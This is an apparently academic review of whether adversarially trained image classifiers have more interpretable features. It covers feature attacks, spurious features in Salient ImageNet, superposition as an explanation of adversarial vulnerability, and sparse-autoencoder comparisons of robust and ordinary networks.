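An earlier study is more informative about whether people understand these neurons. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) reports how 312 workers described 1,200 visualisations of a robust ResNet-50's neurons in their own words. For more than 800 of the visualisations, the average ratings for ease and for confidence were both above 3, though people can be confident and wrong. In a follow-up with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, ten could describe both of the neurons they examined closely. Adversarial training doesn't give every neuron a single meaning, which was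 one difficulty for the others. A neuron could stand for both sky and wires, for example, and one participant noticed another that stood for both zebra patterns and spatulas.

### How a feature attack works

Singla and colleagues introduced the name "feature attack", but the method comes from Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. It looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that most increases the activation $r_j$ of one neuron:

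$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\; r_j(x+\delta).$$

The algorithm is PGD with the neuron's activation in place of the loss, so each step moves the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest. Singla and Feizi used 25 steps of size 40 and set $\rho$ to 500.

A standard ImageNet input holds 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). If these run from 0 to 1, turning a black image white is a change of norm 388, so the feature attack's limit of 500 would never matter. The training budget of 3, spread evenly, is about 2/255 per number. Because the feature attack can change the entire image, it shows what a neuron responds to but doesn't test whether the neuron is stable. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. The feature attack amplified the wires, which showed that the neuron was responding to them.

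Engstrom and colleagues ran the same optimisation on an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one. On the ordinary network, it easily raised a neuron's activation, but the image often still looked like the starting image or filled with patterns people could not recognise. On the robust network, it produced recognisable shapes. The same neuron gave the same kind of shape whether the optimisation started from a photograph or random noise, and that shape also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most.

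The difference arises because the attack uses gradient ascent to add the pattern that raises the neuron's activation most for its size, which need not be the pattern that activates the neuron in photographs. Close to the starting image, a neuron behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixels with weights $w$, so among all changes of norm $\epsilon$, the one along $w$ raises the activation most, by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$.

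Suppose that adding stripes to a horse takes an image change of norm 30 and raises a neuron's activation by 6, or 0.2 per unit of change. In an ordinary network, a faint texture might raise it by 2 per unit. An attack could then raise the activation by 6 with a change of norm 3, and the horse would look untouched. If adversarial training cuts the texture's effect to 0.05 per unit, stripes raise the activation more per unit than the texture does, so the attack adds stripes to the horse. These numbers are invented, but the earlier results on brittle patterns would lead one to expect this mechanism. Engstrom and colleagues argue that a network trained to be insensitive to small changes that people also ignore is more likely to use the features that people use.

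However, adversarial training penalises errors in the class prediction, not movement in single neurons. Two neurons could both change a lot under a small attack as long as their effects cancelled out. Engstrom and colleagues have some evidence that this is unusual. They changed one image to match the activations of another while limiting how far its pixels could move. They came close to a match in the ordinary network with small changes to the image, but in the robust network they could not do so until the limit was much larger than the one used in training. This shows that the robust network's activations are stable as a whole, though an individual neuron could still be an exception.

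Researchers can also get cleaner pictures from ordinary networks by adding penalties for fine noise, or by randomly shifting and rotating the image during the search. Engstrom and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the penalty. Even with these methods, their pictures from the second-to-last layer of ordinary networks were much harder to recognise than those from the robust network.

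The striking pictures from the feature attacks contributed less to the human labels than the heatmaps did. When Singla and colleagues asked which view had been most useful, 43% of answers named the heatmaps, 18% the feature attacks and 32% both. In the explanations that workers wrote for Salient ImageNet, the word for the heatmaps ("highlighted") appears more than 1,200 times and the word for the feature attacks ("amplified") 29 times. This is partly because workers were instructed to use the feature attacks only when a heatmap was unclear. Still, most of the labels seem to be based on where a neuron fires in real photographs, which people can also inspect in ordinary networks.

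### Readable neurons without a readable decision

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, compared the neurons of ordinary and robust ResNet-50s by eye, without asking annotators to rate them against each other. They found synthetic images of the ordinary network's neurons hard to interpret, even when they penalized fine noise, and used the robust network for the human tests that needed such images.

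People could make sense of many neurons in the ordinary network when they looked at photographs instead. Annotators saw three strongly activating photographs from each of two classes and said whether all six shared a pattern. They described patterns such as chain-link fences, which the network associated with ballplayers, and water, which it associated with snorkels. Wong and colleagues then pasted fences and water into photographs of other things. This consistently changed the predictions of a version of the network with a simplified last layer, and sometimes changed those of the original network. So a neuron can respond to something people can see and name in a network that also relies on brittle patterns, though the same neuron may also respond to a faint texture.

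Their main human study compared two versions of the robust network's last layer, not the two networks. The dense version used all 2,048 neurons for every class, while the sparse version used about 39 per class. Annotators saw synthetic pictures of five neurons that the network used for an unnamed class, along with the neurons' weights, and picked which of three photographs the network would consider most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

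Both versions use the same neurons, so adversarial training can't explain the gap. Recognising each of five neurons tells people little about a decision that depends on thousands. The robust network seems to spread its evidence over more neurons than the ordinary one does. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class in the dense layer, the robust network's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 29.0%, while the ordinary network's fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. This suggests that the five neurons per class in Salient ImageNet leave out much of what the network uses. The comparison is rough, because Singla and Feizi chose neurons by average contribution, not by weight alone.

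Wong and colleagues also studied the network's errors. In the robust network with the sparse layer, setting a single neuron to zero corrected 26% of misclassified images. Annotators saw a sample of these images, each with a picture of the responsible neuron, but were not told the correct or incorrect label. They said the picture matched the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen neuron. In most of these errors, then, the neuron had apparently detected something that was in the photograph, and the network had treated it as evidence for the wrong class.

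### Stable, recognisable and wrong

The definition of a robust feature doesn't exclude this kind of mistake. Suppose a classifier has to separate drakes (male ducks) from other birds, with equal numbers of each. Water is visible in 90% of the drake photographs and 10% of the others. A feature that is 1 when there is water and −1 when there is none has a usefulness of $0.9-0.1=0.8$. If no change within the budget can add or remove the water, its robust usefulness is also 0.8. The feature is easy to name and resists attack, but it gives the wrong answer for every drake photographed without water.

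Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet images after adding random noise to the regions that activated the robust network's neurons. The ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of clean drake images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

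However, noise destroys any faint texture in a region along with its recognisable content, and the ordinary network may have depended on the texture of the water rather than on water as people see it. The experiment shows that the region matters to the ordinary network, but not that this network uses the same feature as the robust one.

A follow-up by Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), avoided the problem by using unaltered photographs. It first extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 137 workers labelling the new ones. Of the resulting 5,000 pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. Within each of these classes, the researchers ranked images by how strongly they activated the spurious neurons. For example, an otter in rippling water ranks above one on land. They then compared the accuracy of 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked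 validation images per class. Every model did worse when the spurious cues were missing, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. The same classes tended to have large gaps across models, with an average correlation of 0.69. Otters on land may be harder to recognise for other reasons, so the gap isn't a pure measure of reliance on water. But the agreement between models suggests that most of them had learned to rely on similar spurious cues in the data.

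Adversarially trained networks still relied on spurious cues. Their accuracy on images without the cues was lower than expected from their accuracy on images with them, and they ranked last on this measure among all the types of model. One likely reason is that adversarial training makes networks rely less on brittle evidence, some of which belongs to the object, such as the fine texture of a nose. They would then depend more on the background, where a stretch of water is large and hard to remove. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to these networks, since Wang and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to find the cues and could have missed cues that matter more to other models.

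Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class. One neuron in the robust network responds to flowers, which makes it core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features, 63.8% were core for some other class. A neuron that responds to the body of a car is spurious for "car wheel", and for that class the models were on average 54.2 points *less* accurate on the images with the strongest spurious cues. These photographs often show most of a car, so a type of car is a reasonable answer, and Wang and colleagues treat some of them as labelling errors.

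This means a dictionary feature can have a good name and a stable activation without being good evidence. Even if "flowers" accurately names a feature that no small attack can disturb, the model might be right to rely on it for some outputs but not others.

### Feature attacks on dictionary features

Researchers have since applied the same kind of optimisation to SAEs. *SALVE* (2025) uses it to visualise the SAE features of an image model. The search starts from random noise and maximises

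$$\phi_l(x)-\lambda_{L2}\|x\|_2^2-\lambda_{TV}\,TV(x),$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ is the activation of dictionary feature $l$. The second term keeps pixel values small. The third, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it discourages fine noise. The method also shifts, scales, rotates and crops the image at random during the search. *ADAPT* (2026) extends the idea to the SAE features of language models by searching for prompts that activate them.

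The penalties in *SALVE* make sense for finding out what a feature responds to, but they make the pictures a poor guide to whether the feature is brittle. They suppress the fine patterns that revealed the brittleness of ordinary neurons in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, so even a brittle feature could produce a recognisable picture. A better test would be an attack that starts from a photograph, uses no penalties and keeps the total change to the image small.

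## Attacks that work through overlap between concepts

The experiments so far trace brittleness to faint patterns in the images. Another explanation is that features share dimensions in the network, so a feature can respond to something real and visible and still be easy to disturb. If this is common, a feature that fails a robustness test may still detect what its name suggests.

### How a feature picks up its neighbours

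A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer stores more than $d$ features, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Large layers have room for many extra features because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$.

Suppose feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. The layer's activation vector is the sum $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

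$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; \sum_i a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i) \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The feature's own activation is unchanged because $v_j\cdot v_j=1$. The remaining sum is interference, the false reading of one feature caused by others whose directions overlap with it. Interference would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other.

Interference stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 400 others. If three of them are active at strength 1, the target's reading rises by 0.3 even though the target is absent. The network can cancel this by subtracting 0.3 from every reading and setting negative results to zero.

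If an attacker raises all 400 features by 0.0125 each, the target's reading rises by $400\times0.1\times0.0125=0.5$, which is more than the network subtracts, although the target has not changed. The length of this change is $\sqrt{400}\times0.0125=0.25$. Raising the target directly to get the same reading would take a change of length 0.5, twice as long. The best attack combines the two methods and raises the reading by $\sqrt{1+400\times0.1^2}\approx2.24$ times the length of the change, so a length of about 0.22 is enough.

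*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* explains why the subtraction doesn't protect the network. The subtraction works only while the total interference stays within bounds, and attackers can exceed those bounds by choosing combinations that ordinary images almost never produce. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of how sparse signals can survive compression, has the same limitation. It guarantees recovery with high probability under random conditions, but not against an adversary.

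The lengths in this example measure changes to the features' activations, as if an attacker could set each one separately. An attacker who edited the vector $h$ directly would gain nothing from overlap, because the target's direction has length 1 and $h$ would have to move by at least 0.5 to raise the reading by 0.5. Overlap helps only if small changes to the input can nudge many features at once. This is true by design in the toy models below, where the input is a list of feature values. For a photograph, we would need experiments to find out whether 400 such nudges fit into an invisible change.

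### Toy models of superposition

The idea that overlap could cause adversarial examples comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022). The paper's network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h=Wx$ and rebuilds the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$. When five features had to fit in two dimensions and all of them were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

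In the pentagon, the reading of one feature before the bias and the ReLU is its own value, plus 0.31 times the value of each of its two neighbours, minus 0.81 times the value of each of the two features on the far side. The squares of these five weights add up to 2.5, so the best attack changes the reading by $\sqrt{2.5}\approx1.58$ times the attack's length. Without overlap, the factor would be 1. The sum of 2.5 is also the number of features per dimension (five features in two dimensions), and the two are equal whenever directions of equal length are spread evenly.

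Elhage and colleagues attacked larger versions of this network with changes of up to a tenth of the average input norm. Gradient-based attacks struggled because the ReLU outputs were usually zero, which left no gradient to follow, so they calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* later found a correlation of about 0.99 between the two in toy models. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

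Critics objected that the toy result is only a correlation. A network that stores more features also gives an attacker more features to use, so overlap need not be the cause. They also questioned the measure of features per dimension, which is computed from the size of the weights. In many classifiers, multiplying the weights by a constant raises this measure without changing any prediction. This objection doesn't apply to the toy model, which uses the same weights to compress and rebuild its input, so rescaling them would spoil the reconstruction.

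The most serious objection was that, in experiments on real networks, deep, narrow networks had been harder to attack than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy. If narrow layers force features to overlap more, the theory predicts the reverse. A defender of the theory replied that two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. The critic answered that a thin layer carrying the same information must still pack more of it into each neuron. The comparison doesn't settle much without a measurement of overlap in these networks.

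Wilkinson and Anley's *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition* demonstrates interference in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. One branch of the network classified digits directly from a hidden layer of features. The other compressed the same features into two dimensions, expanded them again and then classified the digit. Accuracy was 95.81% without compression and 94.34% with it. In the two-dimensional space, the directions for 5s lay between those for 3s and those for 0s. When the researchers added together the images that most strongly activated one "3" feature and one "0" feature, the compressed branch classified the result as a 5 with high confidence. The other branch gave no class a high score and slightly favoured 3. Both branches received the same features, so the compression caused the error.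 But the combined image is visibly strange, and Wilkinson and Anley don't claim that their method explains attacks that make only small changes to an image.

### Predicting an attack from the stored directions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, turned the idea into a theory that predicts which change an attacker will choose. They started with an artificial task in which every input number is evidence for one of $K$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A network compresses the input to $m$ dimensions and computes the class scores from there:

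$$h = W_e\,x, \qquad z = W_d\,h .$$

With fewer dimensions than classes, the classes have to share. The networks still reached over 95% accuracy.

This task has two advantages over photographs. The correct answer can be recalculated after any change to the input, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one. Every input number is also genuine evidence about the class, so if the network is fragile, the cause can't be meaningless patterns in the data that happen to predict it.

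Let $w_c$ be the row of $W_d$ that gives the score of class $c$. An attacker who wants the network to answer $t$ instead of the correct class $s$ has to raise the margin $z_t-z_s$. A change $\delta$ to the input moves $h$ by $W_e\delta$, and so it moves the margin by

$$(w_t-w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta \;=\; g\cdot\delta, \qquad g = W_e^\top (w_t-w_s).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g\cdot\delta$ is at most the length of $g$ times the length of $\delta$, and it reaches this maximum when the two point the same way. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the best change is therefore

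$$\delta^\star = \epsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_t-w_s)}{\|W_e^\top (w_t-w_s)\|_2}.$$

Each input number changes in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with $w_t-w_s$. Evidence for classes unrelated to $s$ or $t$ also changes if their directions overlap with this difference.

The paper gives an example of two networks that each represent three classes in two dimensions and differ only in the third class's direction. The source class has direction $(1,0)$ and the target $(0,1)$, so their difference is $(-1,1)$. If the third class lies halfway between them, at $(0.71,0.71)$, its overlap with the difference is zero and the attacker does not change its evidence. If it lies at $(0.71,-0.71)$, the overlap is −1.41, and the attacker lowers its evidence more than that of the source class. The length of $g$ is 1.41 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the same budget moves the margin 41%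 further in the second case.

Stevinson and colleagues then ran PGD, which does not use the formula, and compared its changes with $\delta^\star$ by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored 0. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the output hardly changed the figures. Two attacks that do not use the network's gradients had lower similarities, 0.79 and 0.55, in the largest configuration.

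The high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear network, $g$ is exactly the gradient of the margin, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree whether or not any features overlap. A second group repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and found that their PGD attacks matched the formula almost perfectly (1.00 in all three configurations), even when every class had its own dimension and the attacks failed. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

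The stronger evidence comes from varying the overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class. The attacks used only the features that overlapped, which answers the objection that a network with more features simply has more targets.

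They also varied the number of classes per dimension. The table gives the percentage of inputs still classified correctly under attack with a budget of 0.2, along with the 2026 replication's results.

| Classes per dimension | Stevinson and colleagues, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Stevinson and colleagues, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
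| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robustness falls with crowding in every column. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because ten classes in five dimensions (87.2% and 70.5%) were far more robust than eight classes in two (11.1% and 18.7%). The replication's numbers differ partly because it trained the two-dimensional networks for longer and used a stronger attack, with random starting points and restarts. Stevinson and colleagues also concluded that extra dimensions improve robustness at the same level of crowding. The replication doesn't clearly support this, because five dimensions did worse than two at two classes per dimension, about the same at three and better at four.

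### Why one attack can fool several networks

The same adversarial examples often work against networks that were trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the networks learning the same brittle patterns from the data. The toy networks' training data contain no such patterns, yet attacks can still transfer between them.

The formula for $\delta^\star$ depends only on how the stored directions overlap. If a second network has the same directions but rotated, with $W_e'=QW_e$ and $w_c'=Qw_c$ for some rotation $Q$, then

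$$(QW_e)^\top Q\,(w_t-w_s) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_t-w_s) = W_e^\top (w_t-w_s),$$

and the best attack is the same. So attacks should transfer between networks that arrange their features alike, and the statistics of the data influence that arrangement. Features that are often active together do more damage if they interfere, so training has a reason to keep them from interfering.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions and three kinds of data. When all inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% transferred. In the third kind, each class tended to be active along with its neighbours on a ring, which fixed the order of the directions almost completely, and 98% transferred. The replication found the same trend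 with somewhat different numbers. Stevinson and colleagues report that the directions of paired classes end up at right angles, but in the replication this happened only when there was enough room. In crowded layers, the pairs collapsed onto a shared direction.

This complicates a test from the earlier experiments on brittle patterns. Crawford and colleagues took an attack to exploit patterns in the data if it also affected retrained copies of the network. Nearly every attack in the ring experiment would pass that test, but these attacks exploit only how the networks store their features. The data determine that storage, so the attacks do come from the data in a sense, but the images need not contain a brittle pattern.

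### A clear concept can be brittle

Attacks succeed on the toy networks even though every feature in them is meaningful. Stevinson and colleagues write that the same feature could be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle if it interferes with them. If so, a feature's brittleness depends on how the layer stores it rather than on the concept it represents.

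The definition of Ilyas and colleagues doesn't distinguish a brittle feature from a reliable one whose reading includes interference, because both can fail under attack. Interference is one way that the mixture Goh describes in his objection, of a useful feature and fragile noise, can arise inside a network.

An SAE's features are exposed to the same problem. The encoder detects each feature with a row of weights, which can differ from the feature's decoder direction. Training can tilt this row away from the features that most often interfere. But if the other features' directions span the whole space, no row can be at right angles to all of them and still respond to its own feature. On ordinary images, the bias and the ReLU (or the TopK rule) remove the remaining interference, but an attack could combine many small changes to push it over the threshold.

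If an attacker can make a "stripes" feature fire on a white wall, there are at least two possible reasons. The feature may have learned a faint texture that goes with stripes, in which case its name was incomplete. Or it may respond only to stripes, and the attack may have activated it through small changes to hundreds of other features whose directions overlap with it. The list of active features would not distinguish the two, because the changes to the other features can be too small to make them fire. One would have to check whether the values that change most before the threshold is applied belong to the features whose directions overlap most with "stripes".

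### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues studied the directions that are easiest to find in an image classifier, the rows of last-layer weights that produce the class scores. They trained vision transformers from scratch with an $m$-dimensional bottleneck just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they used $m$ = 2, 3, 5 and 10. The average overlap between two class directions, ignoring sign, fell from 0.61 at $m=2$ to 0.12 at $m=10$.

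For each successful attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they correlated two quantities across the other classes. The first is the side effect the theory predicts for each class $c$, $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, which depends only on the last layer's weights. The second is the effect of the actual pixel change on that class's score, estimated from the gradient. They left out $s$ and $t$ because any successful attack raises the score for $t$ relative to $s$. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

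At a budget of 2/255, the average correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the bottleneck widened from 20 to 100 dimensions. It also fell with wider bottlenecks in two other kinds of network on CIFAR-10, from 0.80 to 0.33 in a ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 in an MLP-Mixer. The correlation can also be high without a bottleneck. In transformers without one, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions holding most of the last layer's variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

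These correlations show that the geometry of the last layer shapes an attack's side effects, but not that the attack needs those side effects to succeed. Any movement of the activations changes each class's score by the overlap between that class's direction and the movement. In two dimensions, an attack can hardly move towards the target class without also changing other classes' scores in the predicted way. With ten nearly perpendicular directions, there are few predicted side effects to correlate with, and an attack could work just as well without them.

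Accuracy under attack is a more direct test. If overlap between classes were the main weakness, widening the bottleneck should have made the transformers more robust, as it did in the toy networks. These results are for CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 2/255 and include accuracy on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise.

| Dimensions | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
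|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these numbers to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. If it were, accuracy under attack should fall along with accuracy on corrupted images as the bottleneck narrows, but it barely changes. That lack of change is also a problem for their own explanation. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap between classes but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. Relative to clean accuracy, there was no improvement. The attack made the narrowest network misclassify 80% of the images it had classified correctly, and the widest 85%.

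One possible defence is that the bottleneck changes only the last step. The earlier layers have 384 dimensions and may hold many more features than that, so most of the interference could occur there, where this experiment doesn't measure it. Another is that the attack is strong enough to break all four networks, hiding a difference that a weaker attack might reveal. Both are plausible, but this experiment provides no evidence for either. Testing the earlier layers would require a dictionary, since their features have no labels, and Stevinson and colleagues made only a preliminary attempt at this with CLIP.

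They conclude that the toy experiments show superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but do not show that it is necessary. An attack will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and superposition may be the main weakness only where a network is short of dimensions. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved whether the mechanism is necessary or common in deep networks in general.

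### Superposition as a general explanation

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. Part of its evidence comes from dictionaries trained on ResNet-18 networks.

Overlap can explain a little of the shifted-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on attacked cats labelled "deer" learned to recognise real deer. The best attack, according to the formula, raises the target's own evidence and everything that overlaps with it, so an attack towards "deer" should leave faint traces of real deer features in the image. It's less clear why a new classifier would rely on these traces when the picture plainly shows a cat and the cat predicts the training label just as well. An ordinary network's reliance on faint patterns seems to need a separate explanation. Stevinson and colleagues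 present their mechanism as a complement to the one based on brittle patterns, not a replacement.

The other kind of evidence comes from adversarial training. If overlap causes the vulnerability, networks trained to resist attacks should store fewer features, or at least features that overlap less. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks with 80% of the input's norm.

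Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction on trained image classifiers. They trained an SAE on a layer and worked out the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each dictionary feature. From these shares they calculated an effective number of features,

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F=4$. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

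Adversarial training raised the effective number of features in some networks and lowered it in others. In small networks that separated only two classes of simple images, the number rose to as much as double. With ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features while late layers gained them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the result contradicts the simple hypothesis. They argue that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, and only a network short of capacity has to drop some.

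The finding shows that robust networks do not always store fewer features. It is less decisive about interference, because $F$ counts the features that share the activation, not how much their directions overlap. A network could store more features but arrange them so that their overlap is less useful to an attack. The count also depends on the SAE, which may split one feature into several.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training removes a network's brittle features, so the remaining ones need less room. To test this, Elimadi trained a toy network to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2, to stand in for brittle features. After adversarial training, the network no longer represented exactly those 70, at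 each of four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, an ordinary network kept all 100.

The experiment's design makes this result hard to avoid. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1 with these values, which is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take. The network therefore could not learn to read those features reliably under attack. It also reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels, so "brittle" here means only "weak". As a next step, Elimadi suggests using SAEs to look for the same pattern in real networks.

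## Dictionaries of ordinary and adversarially trained networks compared

Researchers choose the features of a toy model, so they can measure exactly how much the stored directions overlap. The features of a real image classifier are not known, so in 2025 two groups used SAEs to estimate superposition and compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones. One group found less superposition in robust classifiers trained on ImageNet. The other, Bereska and colleagues, found that robust networks sometimes have more features.

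### Reconstruction error as a measure of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used ResNet-18 classifiers that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training at $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the outputs of the four stages of each network, with eight dictionary features for every channel. They first standardised each network's activations so that a network with smaller activations would not have a smaller squared error just because of their scale.

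With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition. An SAE of fixed size can't learn every feature of a network that stores very many features. A limit of 8 or 16 active units also leaves out more features when more are active on each image. When feature directions are closer together, the SAE is more likely to confuse a strong feature with its neighbours.

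These are good reasons to expect more superposition to raise the error. But a lower error shows that there is less superposition only if nothing else lowers the error. Gorton and Lewis considered whether something else might, and wrote that "we don't have any hypotheses for what that could be".

Gorton and Lewis call their networks ResNet-18s but give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. Either the name or the widths must be wrong, and a ResNet-50 has four times as many channels in each stage for representing features. The comparison between budgets should still hold if all the networks had the same architecture.

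### What else could lower the error

One candidate is how a layer's variance is spread over its dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and an SAE can reproduce it by using two units per direction, one for each sign. At most one unit in each pair is active at a time, so an SAE with 16 units, at most 8 of them active at once, can reproduce the top eight directions exactly.

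Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, and the variance along the $i$-th most important direction is proportional to $1/i$. The first eight directions then account for 52% of the variance, and this simple SAE leaves an error of 48%. If the variance falls off faster, as $1/i^{1.5}$, the error is only 20%. This drop doesn't depend on any assumption about features or their overlap. A trained SAE would do at least as well in both cases.

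Adversarial training seems to concentrate the variance in this way, at least in a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens. One copy had ordinary training, and six had adversarial training of different strengths, with small attacks on the token embeddings. SAEs with an average L0 of 32 reconstructed the activations of the most robust suitable copy with a squared error of 1.129, compared with 1.160 for the ordinary copy. The difference was only 2.7%, but it was much larger than the variation between SAEs trained from different random starts.

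Elimadi also measured how quickly the variance falls off from one direction to the next, which requires no SAE. It fell off faster as adversarial training got stronger. Elimadi reasonably presents this as confirmation that the lower error isn't an artefact of SAE training. But a steeper fall-off can lower the error by itself, which is the hypothesis that Gorton and Lewis were missing. In vision, *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that one method of adversarial training lowered the effective dimensionality of a ResNet-18, a measure of the model's complexity, by 24.0% on average. If the activations of each stage also occupy fewer dimensions, the robust networks' activations were easier for the SAEs to reconstruct.

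The two explanations could both be true, since dropping features may well steepen a network's fall-off. One could separate them by training SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same variances and correlations as each network's activations, because such noise contains no sparse features. If the SAEs trained on the robust network's version still had a lower error by the same margin, the difference in error would not be evidence about superposition.

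Robust networks may also compute fewer features. They are usually less accurate on clean images, so they have presumably lost some distinctions between classes, which could make their dictionaries easier to learn. There would be less superposition in that sense, but this would not show that the remaining features are any cleaner.

Even a perfect reconstruction leaves open which features a dictionary should contain. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest possible case, in which all activation vectors lie along one direction $v$, so that each equals $a v$ for some number $a$. Take any direction $u$ at right angles to $v$ and give the dictionary two features with directions

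$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u .$$

When $a$ is positive, both features fire with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, so their parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a v$. Two more features pointing the opposite way handle negative $a$. This works for any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees and any choice of $u$. At 80 degrees, the features' cosine similarity, in absolute value, is only 0.17 with $v$ and at most 0.03 with the features of a second dictionary built from a direction perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but they have practically no features in common, and neither contains $v$, the only direction in the activations.

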